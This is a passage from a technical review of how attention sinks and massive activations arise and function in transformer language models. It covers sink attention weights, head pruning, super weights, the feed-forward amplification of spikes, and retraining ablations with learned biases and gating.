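| Sink weight | From the sink | From the other tokens | Head output |
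|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | (1.9, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1.9, 0.5) |
| 0.40 | (0.8, 0) | (0, 6) | (0.8, 6) |

The sink's value vector is the same for both queries, but its contribution differs by a factor of 2.4 and that of the other tokens by a factor of 12. Subtracting the sink's average contribution, (1.35, 0), leaves an error of 0.55 on each query. If the sink's value vector were (0, 0), its contribution would no longer differ between the queries, but that of the other tokens would still differ by a factor of 12.

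The weight can change even when the sink attracts both queries equally. Fu and colleagues rewrite the share of attention left for other tokens as a sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $z_{t,j}$ for the attention score before the softmax,

$$1 - A_{t,s} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\log \sum_{j \ne s} e^{z_{t,j}} - z_{t,s}\Big)$$

The sink's attention weight depends on how its score compares with the combined scores of the other tokens, so the weight can vary even when the sink's score is constant. In the example, let $e^{z_{t,s}}$ be 19 for both queries. If the other tokens' exponentials add up to 1, the sink receives 19/20, or 0.95, of the attention. If the second query closely matches one earlier word and their sum rises to 28.5, the sink receives 19/47.5, or 0.40. The other tokens get most of the attention only if their exponentials add up to more than 19.

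This variation remains after mean replacement. The spike dominates the sink token's normalized vector, so holding the spike at its mean makes the sink's key and value nearly constant. The queries and all the other keys can still vary, and so can the attention weights.

There is evidence that the attention weights on sink tokens vary. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that these weights range from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens in LLaMA2-7B. They conclude, partly from retraining experiments, that sinks scale a head's output according to context. But some of that range only reflects differences between heads, and if a head's weight never changed, a constant could replace it. Fu and colleagues find that many heads are nearly always closed, while a fixed minority contributes most of the output.

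At least some heads do switch with the input, though. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that are active on some kinds of text and idle on others. In Llama-2-7B, the damage from zeroing a single head's output can depend on whether the text comes from Wikipedia or the code site GitHub. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) likewise describes heads that do useful work for some queries and suppress their output for others.

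### Does the sink write anything useful?

Sun, Chen and colleagues believe the sink's vector is useful in itself. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, they plotted what the two spike tokens contribute to the attention output at each position. The contributions were nearly identical across positions and similar for other inputs. They concluded that the model uses these tokens to add a constant bias to the attention output.

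When a sink's attention weight is near 1, it can change from query to query while the sink's contribution stays nearly constant. If the weight falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the sink's contribution shrinks by only 4%, while that of the other tokens grows fivefold. What the head passes on can therefore change a lot even when the sink's contribution barely changes.

The opposing view is that the sink adds almost nothing to a head's output because its value vector is small. Gu and colleagues found that the first token of LLaMA3-8B has a hidden state with a far larger norm than other tokens, but keys and values with much smaller norms. It still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. They describe the sink as a bias on the keys that stores surplus attention and adds nothing to the values. The survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues lists similar observations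 in BERT, vision transformers, Llama and OLMo, and treats them as confirming that sinks let heads do nothing.

The vectors vary a good deal in how small they are. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that, in two models with ordinary attention, the value vector at the first position is 0.42 and 0.36 times as long as those from the fifth position on. These ratios are well above zero, but they average over all heads, and the first token received only 6% and 11% of the attention, so the vectors in strong sink heads may be much smaller.

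*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) directly measures how image tokens that act as sinks affect the output in language models that also take images. In models whose layers all use full attention, these tokens have value vectors less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's. They take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changes the output vector's direction (the cosine between the two versions is at least 0.98, where 1 means the same direction).

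Gemma-4 is an exception because the image sinks in some of its layers contribute substantially to the output. In these layers, each token can attend only to a window of nearby tokens, so image tokens cannot reach the sink at the start of the text. The image sinks there have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing their contribution greatly changes the output's direction, with cosines of 0.02 to 0.67 between the outputs before and after removal.

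A sink with a short value vector can also supply a large share of the output. Suppose $\mathbf{v}_s$ is a tenth as long as $\mathbf{r}_t$ and the sink's weight is 0.95. In units of the length of $\mathbf{r}_t$, the sink contributes 0.095 and the other tokens together contribute 0.05, so the sink supplies the larger part of a small output.

Direction matters as well. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), the sink's value vector tends to point partly opposite to the content from the other tokens. This affects where a head is quietest. The length of $\mathbf{o}_t$ is smallest when

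$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_t \cdot (\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{v}_s)}{\|\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{v}_s\|^2}$$

If $\mathbf{v}_s$ is a tenth as long as $\mathbf{r}_t$ and the cosine between them is −0.5, the head's output is smallest when the sink's attention weight is about 0.95. At that weight, the sink's vector cancels part of the remaining content. At higher weights, the output grows again and turns toward the sink's own direction. Attending only to a sink with a small value vector therefore makes the head's output small, but does not minimize it.

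These measurements don't show whether the model uses the small vector. Fu and colleagues tested this by setting the first token's value vector to zero but keeping its key, so the token still absorbed attention. They did this in every head, and separately in only the heads that give the first token more than 75% of their attention on average. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks and the score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

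| Model | First token's value vector | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Unchanged | 70.36 | 75.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Zero in strong sink heads | 70.38 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | Zero in all heads | 64.10 | 50.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | Unchanged | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | Zero in strong sink heads | 67.09 | 79.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | Zero in all heads | 65.90 | 74.67 |

The first token's value vector appears to be dispensable in strong sink heads, which is better evidence than its length that it contributes almost nothing there. Zeroing the vector everywhere lowers Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by 25 points, so it is hard to accept Fu and colleagues' description of the loss as negligible for that model. The vector evidently has some effect in heads that rely less on the sink. The result therefore supports the claim that the vector contributes almost nothing in the strongest sink heads of two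 Qwen3 models, but does not settle whether the claim holds for LLaMA2, where Sun, Chen and colleagues made their observations.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that handle several kinds of input, such as sound and text, and argues that a sink's value vector can be useful even when it is small. Rotating the heads' outputs toward the sink's value direction, without changing their length, improved performance. This is some evidence that later layers use that direction. But with the length fixed, increasing the component along the sink's direction shrinks the other components, so the gain might instead come from damping unhelpful content.

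Rounding a sink token's value vector $\mathbf{v}_s$ can harm a model even if the vector carries no information. Su, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the small values of sink tokens were highly sensitive to quantization, the storage of numbers at low precision. The attention head multiplies any rounding error in $\mathbf{v}_s$ by a large attention weight and adds the result at nearly every position. Keeping the vector small may matter more to the model's performance than preserving anything the vector contains.

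### Removing whole heads

If a sink head is idle, it should be possible to delete it. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input, the researchers scored every head, zeroed the outputs of heads whose scores passed a threshold, and measured accuracy on MMLU. They compared twelve scores, including average attention to the first token and the average norm of the head's output.

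Choosing heads by their attention to the first token allowed 4.61% of heads to be removed on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised this to 12.18%. The most reliable score was the length of a head's output vector relative to those of other heads in its layer. Many idle heads are therefore not first-token sink heads, and may instead spread their attention over several tokens with small value vectors. Some heads with a strong sink still produce output that the model needs.

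The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because it sets one score against the best of eleven, chosen separately for each model. It also includes four versions of OLMo-2-7B, the model in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations. To select 15% of heads in the instruction-tuned version on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to count any head that gave the first token more than 7.7% of its attention, a share that hardly qualifies as a sink. Without the OLMo-2 models, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%.

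Because the selection changes with each input, a head removed for one question can be kept for the next. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) instead removed heads permanently, starting with those that attend most to the start token. Removing strong sink heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B had almost no effect on MMLU scores. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B.

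A model can collapse without its first token, yet deleting the heads that attend to that token has little effect, because the two interventions change a head's output in opposite ways. Dropping the first token from the cache forces every sink head to pass on other content at full strength. Deleting a sink head only removes an output that was already close to zero.

Losses are larger on measures other than multiple-choice accuracy. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B at 25%, its multiple-choice average fell from 0.673 to 0.631, while perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. On GSM8K, which requires written solutions to school mathematics problems, pruning at 12.5% lowered accuracy from 0.392 to 0.263 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.861 to 0.317 in Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B lost only about five points each. Two other pruning methods did more damage on GSM8K, so sink attention is still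 a comparatively good guide to which heads can be removed.

Sok and colleagues picked the heads by their attention on MMLU questions as the model produced the first token of its answer. A head that is idle at that point may become active partway through a calculation, which would be expected if the sink weight works as a switch. Alternatively, small errors may accumulate over a long written solution, which cannot happen in a one-token answer. Recording the same heads' sink weights while the intact model solves GSM8K problems would help distinguish these explanations.

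## How the weights produce a massive activation and turn it into a sink

Interventions show that many models depend on their massive activations, but they don't explain how the activations arise. Massive activations appear in the same channels for almost any text, so a small set of weights probably produces them, and several groups have identified these weights.

### What marks the first token

In a causal model the first token can attend only to itself. A softmax over a single score is always 1, so the query and key have no effect, and the attention block reduces to

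$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1) = \sum_{i} \mathbf{W}_O^{(i)\top}\,\mathbf{W}_V^{(i)\top}\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1 = \mathbf{W}_{VO}^{\top}\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1$ is the first token's normalized vector, and $\mathbf{W}_V^{(i)}$ and $\mathbf{W}_O^{(i)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $i$. The same matrix $\mathbf{W}_{VO}$ therefore acts on the first token of every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this matrix moves almost any first token's vector toward the same direction, which an early feed-forward block then amplifies. This would explain why nearly every token in the vocabulary produces a massive activation when it comes first.

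Later tokens go through the same value and output matrices, but each head averages over several tokens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate the effect with a simple model. They assume that all value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with a common axis, and that they otherwise point in random directions. If a head gives token $i$ the weight $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output $\mathbf{c}$ is

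$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{c}\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token this is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the expected squared length is then 0.325 and the length is about 0.57.

The measured differences are smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first attention block's output has a length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. A gap of 6% seems too small to explain why the first token spikes and the second does not, so the direction of the output probably matters too. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer signal in LLaMA-2. In its first layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so heads attend more to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so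 it is the only one that must take in its own value vector. A single neuron in the first feed-forward block then separated first tokens from all later ones.

Blocking a token from attending to anything before it can be enough to make it a sink. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Siquan Li and colleagues in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink this way.

Mistral is an exception, and seems to recognize the start token's embedding rather than the first position. Removing the start token lowers the sink ratio from 87.5% to 1.9% in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but only from 93.7% to 89.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the ratio hardly changes from the third layer on. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on the start token to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens cannot attend to the start of the text.

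### How delimiters come to behave like first tokens

Early attention may process periods and line breaks as if no tokens came before them, even though some usually do. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the learned gain in RMSNorm, so their vectors are longer than those of other tokens after normalization. In many early heads, a delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever the context. The attention block therefore applies nearly the same fixed linear map to a delimiter as it does to a first token.

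Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found that delimiters can reach very large norms without attention. They removed all attention blocks from LLaMA2-7B and fed it each vocabulary entry alone. The period, the Chinese period, the line break and the start token were four of the five entries with the largest norms after the second layer.

Attention must still play some part, because only the first period spikes in the intact model. A feed-forward block gives identical outputs for identical inputs, and position enters LLaMA2 only through attention, so only attention can keep a second period from spiking. One conjecture that would explain both findings is that a delimiter's embedding already points roughly in the right direction, and its attention to itself merely keeps other content from changing that direction.

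### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

In LLaMA2-7B, the spike appears in the feed-forward block of the second layer. Wang and colleagues measured the average norm of first tokens as 3.49 before the block and 932 after it.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues derive this jump from the block's formula. Each neuron $i$ multiplies two readings of the normalized input $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, one through a gate row $\mathbf{g}_i$ and one through an up row $\mathbf{u}_i$. The weight $w_{ki}$ carries the product to output channel $k$. Suppose that SiLU leaves the gate reading unchanged. Then

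$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top \mathbf{U}_k\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad \mathbf{U}_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{u}_i^\top$$

Replacing $\mathbf{U}_k$ with its symmetric part, $\mathbf{S}_k = \frac{1}{2}(\mathbf{U}_k + \mathbf{U}_k^\top)$, does not change $y_k$. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_m$ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors $\mathbf{s}_m$, so $y_k$ is a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_m \lambda_m(\mathbf{s}_m\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$.

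For the spike channels of LLaMA2-7B, one eigenvalue is far larger than all the others. Call it $\lambda_\star$ and its eigenvector $\mathbf{s}_\star$. Because $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ (the derivation moves the gain into the weights), its projection onto $\mathbf{s}_\star$ is $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Therefore

$$y_k \approx \lambda_\star(\mathbf{s}_\star\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\cos^2\theta$$

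The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which omits the square on $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\cos\theta = 0.5$, the correct multiplier of $\lambda_\star$ is 1,024, while the printed one is 32. Reversing the input would also flip the spike's sign in the printed version, but the square keeps the sign unchanged.

Few tokens spike because the response depends on the square of the cosine. For a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the multiplier averages 1. A token with a cosine of 0.5 therefore gets about a thousand times the response of a typical token.

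One eigenvalue dominates because the spike channels have unusually large weights $w_{ki}$ from certain neurons whose gate and up rows are nearly parallel. Each such neuron adds a term approximately proportional to $w_{ki}\,\mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{g}_i^\top$, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also find that all spike channels share nearly the same $\mathbf{s}_\star$, so an input that triggers one triggers them all, in fixed proportions.

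Wang and colleagues found a similar mechanism by fitting a linear approximation to the block. Only one input direction made the norm explode, and first tokens had a large component along it. When they removed that component just before the block, the high norms disappeared and the model produced random text. They also found the cancellation in the weights of layer 31, near the end of the network. The linear approximation of what this layer adds has a negative eigenvalue in nearly the spike's direction, so the layer subtracts a vector much like the one the second layer added.

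### One input channel or a direction?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, object that SiLU usually changes its input. For first tokens in six models, they measured the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths between the gate readings before and after SiLU, both of which would be 1 if SiLU had no effect. They also identified one input channel per model that seems to control the spike, and the neurons through which it acts.

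| Model | Cosine | Length ratio | Gating channel | Value that triggers a spike | Main neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | High | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | High | 2427, 198 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | High | 1417 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | Low | 0, 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | Low | 11696, 1368 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | Low | 5601, 3295, 3750 |

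They conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately satisfies the assumption, although DeepSeek-R1-8B comes close. The two Qwen-type models clearly fail it. But the check covers every neuron in the block, while the spike depends on very few. SiLU turns 8 into 7.997 and −8 into −0.003, so a block with many negative gate readings fails the check even if SiLU leaves the readings of its most active neurons almost unchanged. The failure therefore undermines the derivation for the whole block, but not necessarily for the neurons that produce the spike.

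Their own account starts with the input to the second layer's feed-forward block, which they examined by running LLaMA-3.2-1B on sequences of five random tokens. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894.

Mao and colleagues tested whether this channel triggers the spike by giving the block random inputs. They drew every channel from a heavy-tailed distribution with random signs, then swapped the largest value into channel 894. The output contained massive activations, which did not appear when the largest value was swapped into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead. A heavier tail, which makes the largest value larger, raised the peak output from about 40 to about 400. Because the random inputs had no meaning, the block must be responding to the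 number in that channel.

They also derive what happens as the value $x$ in channel $i$ grows while the other channels stay fixed. Every gate and up reading becomes roughly proportional to $x$. SiLU passes the positive gate readings and removes the negative ones, so each surviving product grows as $x^2$:

$$\mathbf{y} \approx x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\boldsymbol{\omega}_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\|\mathbf{w}_j\| & \text{if } g_{ji} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

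Here $g_{ji}$ and $u_{ji}$ are neuron $j$'s gate and up weights for channel $i$, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the neuron's column of output weights, and $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ is that column scaled to length 1. For channel 894, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$. Its output column has large entries only in the few spike channels. If a low value triggers the spike, the same argument applies with $x$ going to minus infinity.

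The two accounts agree that one neuron or a few write a fixed pattern into the residual stream, and that the pattern's size grows with the square of a number computed from the input. They differ on whether that number is the input's projection onto a direction, which can combine many channels, or comes mainly from one channel. If most of $\mathbf{s}_\star$ lies in a single channel, the accounts coincide.

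A further experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that channel 894 alone does not explain the sink. In ten ordinary sentences, they overwrote that channel of the first token and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The average was 0.89 in the unmodified model and stayed there for any value down to −2.5. It fell to 0.46, and the massive activations vanished, only when the value was below about −7.5. Yet later tokens have values around zero in that channel and do not spike. Something else in the first token's vector must therefore help to trigger the spike, or the sink does not need the spike. Some of the remaining 0.46 is automatic, because the first token gives itself all its attention. In a ten-token sentence, even attention would give the first token an average of 0.29.

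### The role of the normalization gain

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, show that the normalization step just before the feed-forward block (RMSNorm) contributes to the massive activation. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations emerge at layer 7. In earlier layers, the RMSNorm outputs for the first token and the other tokens have similar norms, but at layer 7 the first token's output has a much larger norm.

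RMSNorm sets every vector to the same length and then applies the same per-channel gains, so a vector's final length depends on which channels hold the token's content. With gains of (5, 1, 1, 1), the normalized vector (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes (10, 0, 0, 0), while (0, 2, 0, 0) stays the same. A neuron that weights the first two channels equally and squares the result responds 25 times as strongly to the first vector. Shi and colleagues find that the first token's content at layer 7 is unusually concentrated in the channels with the largest gains. They conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of the spike and that the gain regulates its scale.

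After layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across layers and across inputs from different tasks. The model has no start token, so a shared embedding cannot explain the similarity. Shi and colleagues report a single emergence layer in models of different sizes and families, but in several Gemma models, as described earlier, the massive activations build up over many layers.

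### From spike to sink

A spike affects attention only after another normalization, which removes most of what distinguishes one spike token from another. Take two tokens with four channels each. Before the spike, token A is (0, 0, 1, 2) and token B is (0, 0, −3, 1). The feed-forward block then writes large values into the first two channels, in the same proportion for both tokens:

| | Token A | Token B |
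|---|---|---|
| With the spike | (1000, −500, 1, 2) | (1200, −600, −3, 1) |
| After RMSNorm | (1.789, −0.894, 0.002, 0.004) | (1.789, −0.894, −0.004, 0.001) |
| Key | (6.26, 0.89) | (6.25, 0.90) |
| Key without the spike | (−2.68, 0.00) | (−3.16, 4.43) |

The keys come from a matrix that maps the four channels to (3, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1). The two keys clearly differ without the spike but are almost identical with it, because the third and fourth channels are then close to zero. The value vectors are nearly identical for the same reason.

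A query of (1, 0) gives both spike tokens a score of about 6.3 before scaling. If most of a head's queries point that way, the head will attend to either token, whatever word it is. A head whose queries are near (−1, 0) will give both very little attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the same arrangement in real models. After the spike appears in LLaMA2-7B, the normalized vectors of different spike tokens have cosine similarities close to 1 with each other, and in practice their keys occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space. In sink heads, ordinary queries lie closer to these keys than to other tokens' keys.

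In models such as LLaMA, attention also rotates keys according to position, so two identical keys at different distances from the query can get somewhat different scores.

The spike also makes the normalized vector less sensitive to later additions. Peng and colleagues show that a small addition $\delta\mathbf{x}$ changes the normalized vector by about $\delta\mathbf{x}_\perp / r$, where $\delta\mathbf{x}_\perp$ is the part of the addition perpendicular to the original vector and $r$ is the original vector's root mean square. They use this to explain why the direction stays stable during training, but it also applies to what the middle layers add. For token A, $r$ is 559 with the spike and 1.1 without it, so with the spike the same perpendicular addition has about 1/500 of the effect.

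### Super weights

If one neuron writes most of the spike, removing a single weight may be enough to suppress it. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified such weights in several models. The method looks for a layer in which one neuron and one output channel both have extreme values, because the weight connecting them must produce most of that output. The search takes one run of the model on one prompt. In Llama-7B, the weight connects neuron 7003 to channel 3968 in the third layer.

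| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Deleting a single super weight does far more damage than deleting 7,000 other weights, some of them larger. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that five models collapsed after such a deletion. In OLMo-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, deleting weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. A super weight matters because it connects an extremely active neuron to a spike channel, so it cannot be identified by size alone.

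The last row of the table shows that restoring the massive activation after the super weight is removed recovers only about 43% of the lost accuracy and leaves perplexity above 700. This suggests that the super weight does more than create the massive activation. The 43% may be too high, because two of the seven benchmark scores match the unchanged model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%.

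One likely reason is that the weight acts on every token. Neuron 7003 also has small activations on ordinary tokens. Deleting the weight removes their contribution to channel 3968, and restoring the massive activation does not bring that contribution back.

Some models have several super weights. Yu and colleagues list six in Phi-3-mini and four in OLMo-7B, and those in OLMo-7B are all in different layers. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a possible counterpart in mixture-of-experts models, where a few experts are similarly important.

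### When the circuit fires on the wrong tokens

Some language models eventually drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat a single word many times. Yona and colleagues traced this failure to the circuit that creates the sink.

LLaMA-2's first attention layer in effect detects whether a token is alone, and it responds in almost the same way to a long run of identical tokens. If the whole text is one repeated token, every position ends up with the same hidden state as the first. Text before the repetitions also receives attention, but its share shrinks as the run grows. Suppose five earlier tokens each have an exponentiated attention score 20 times that of a repeated token. After $n$ repetitions their combined share is $100/(100+n)$, which is 50% after 100 repetitions and 9% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove that the last token's representation converges to that of the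 repeated token on its own as the run grows.

Once the repeated tokens resemble a first token, the neurons that create the spike fire on them too. The repeated tokens' norms then rise to about the level of the start token's, and they attract a similar amount of attention. Creating a sink took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the norms of both the start token and the repeated tokens, which is direct evidence that the same mechanism raises both.

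Yona and colleagues then repaired the failure by editing one neuron, number 7890 in LLaMA-2-7B. At every position after the first, they held it at the value it takes on the second token. The model could then repeat the word, and its scores on five benchmarks changed by less than one point. The edit should also weaken the spike on the first period, although neuron 10411 can still contribute to it. This suggests that the model can work without much of that spike as long as the first token keeps its own.

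The explanation is incomplete. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks in LLaMA-2, and the other models' first attention layers did not behave the same way.

### How far the weights reduce the phenomenon

Researchers using different methods have found the same few neurons. Yona and colleagues set neurons to zero and checked whether the high norms fell, Yu and colleagues looked for extreme values in both the input and the output of a weight, and Mao and colleagues calculated each neuron's coefficient $\alpha_j$ from the weights.

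| Model | Yona and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 7003 | 7003 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7890, 10411 | 7890 | 10411, 7890 |
| Llama 3 8B family | 198, 2427 | not listed | 2427, 198 |
| Mistral-7B | 7310, 8572 | 7310 | not tested |

The model in the third row, which Mao and colleagues tested, is a DeepSeek model built on Llama. The output channels also match. The super weight in LLaMA-2-7B writes to channel 2533, one of the two spike channels that Sun, Chen and colleagues found by measuring activations.

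This makes it hard to argue that a massive activation cannot be reduced to simpler parts. In these models it is approximately a fixed column of weights, or a mix of two or three similar columns, multiplied by the square of one reading of the token's vector. If a decomposition fails to represent it compactly, the problem may be the decomposition. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) gives an example. A common way to compress a weight matrix is to keep only its strongest patterns, and the number kept is the rank of the approximation. Restoring a super weight, which is a single number, took a rank of at least 1,500. The paper reports similar results in a layer without a super weight, so the difficulty comes from the method rather than from massive activations.

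However, the reduction covers only how the model produces the vector. The amount of attention the sink receives still varies with the rest of the text, so a full description of the few neurons that create the spike could still miss information in the attention weights.

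## Retraining models with a different architecture

LLaMA2-7B's performance collapses without its massive activations, but this doesn't explain what they do. Researchers can investigate their function by training a new model with an added component that could perform it. If massive activations or attention sinks then don't form, the component can replace them, and its design suggests what they did.

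### Learned biases in GPT-2

Sun, Chen and colleagues, who see spike tokens as makeshift biases, suspected that a model with real biases would not need them. They gave every head a learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and a learned value $\mathbf{v}'$, which together act like an extra token that is the same for every text:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;\mathbf{k}',\mathbf{v}') = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\ \ \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ \mathbf{v}'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

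The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d$ is their length. The researchers trained three small GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each. One was standard, one had a learned sink token in front of every text, and one had the learned biases. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04. (The paper calls this a perplexity, but for a model of this size it must be the loss, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 21.)

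Massive activations disappeared only in the model with learned biases. Most of that model's attention went to $\mathbf{k}'$, even in the first layer. Prepending a sink token did not remove massive activations, probably because the sink token is still an ordinary token in the residual stream. Later layers compute its key from its normalized vector, so a massive activation is a convenient way to make that key stand out. Each head has its own learned biases, so they bypass the residual stream.

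Three other kinds of bias also failed to remove massive activations. One added a constant vector to each head's output, and another added an extra channel to the queries and keys. The third set both $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ to zero, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Evan Miller had proposed that change in 2023 under the name softmax-off-by-one.

### Adding a vector or scaling the rest

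A learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$ split a head's output the same way a sink token does. If token $t$ gives attention $a_t$ to $\mathbf{k}'$, the head adds $a_t\mathbf{v}'$ and multiplies the rest by $1-a_t$. An and colleagues separated these two effects by training five GPT-2 models, again on about 2 billion tokens each. In the table, $\mathbf{o}_t$ is the output of standard attention and $S(x)$ is a learned factor that depends on the input.

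| Variant | Head output | Extreme activations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\mathbf{o}_t$ | Present |
| Fixed vector added | $\mathbf{o}_t + \mathbf{v}'$ | Present |
| Vector added in a variable amount | $\mathbf{o}_t + a_t\mathbf{v}'$ | Present |
| Learned key and value | $(1-a_t)\,\mathbf{o}_t + a_t\mathbf{v}'$ | Absent |
| Variable scaling only | $S(x)\,\mathbf{o}_t$ | Absent |

The extreme activations disappeared only when the head could scale down the content from other tokens by a variable amount. An added vector was neither necessary nor sufficient. This is the main evidence for An and colleagues' view that sinks scale a head's output according to context.

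The scaling model was also much easier to compress. Storing the weights in 8 bits raised its perplexity on WikiText2 from 26.95 to 29.22, while the standard model's rose from 27.24 to 93.44.

Their conclusion does not fully explain why softmax-off-by-one failed. Softmax-off-by-one also scales a head's output by a context-dependent factor, yet the massive activations remained. One possible reason is that its extra score is fixed at zero. With 1,024 equally scored tokens in the context, all their scores would have to fall to about −9.9 to shrink the output to 5%. A head with a learned key can instead raise that key's score to about 9.9 and leave the others near zero. A substitute may therefore need to make a head's output easy to shrink, as well as scale it according to context.

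### Ablations in a 7-billion-parameter model

The largest set of such comparisons for dense models comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch many times, changing one part of the design or training recipe each time. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. Their sink ratio is slightly broader than the usual one. It counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average, so a sink on a period can count too.

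| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

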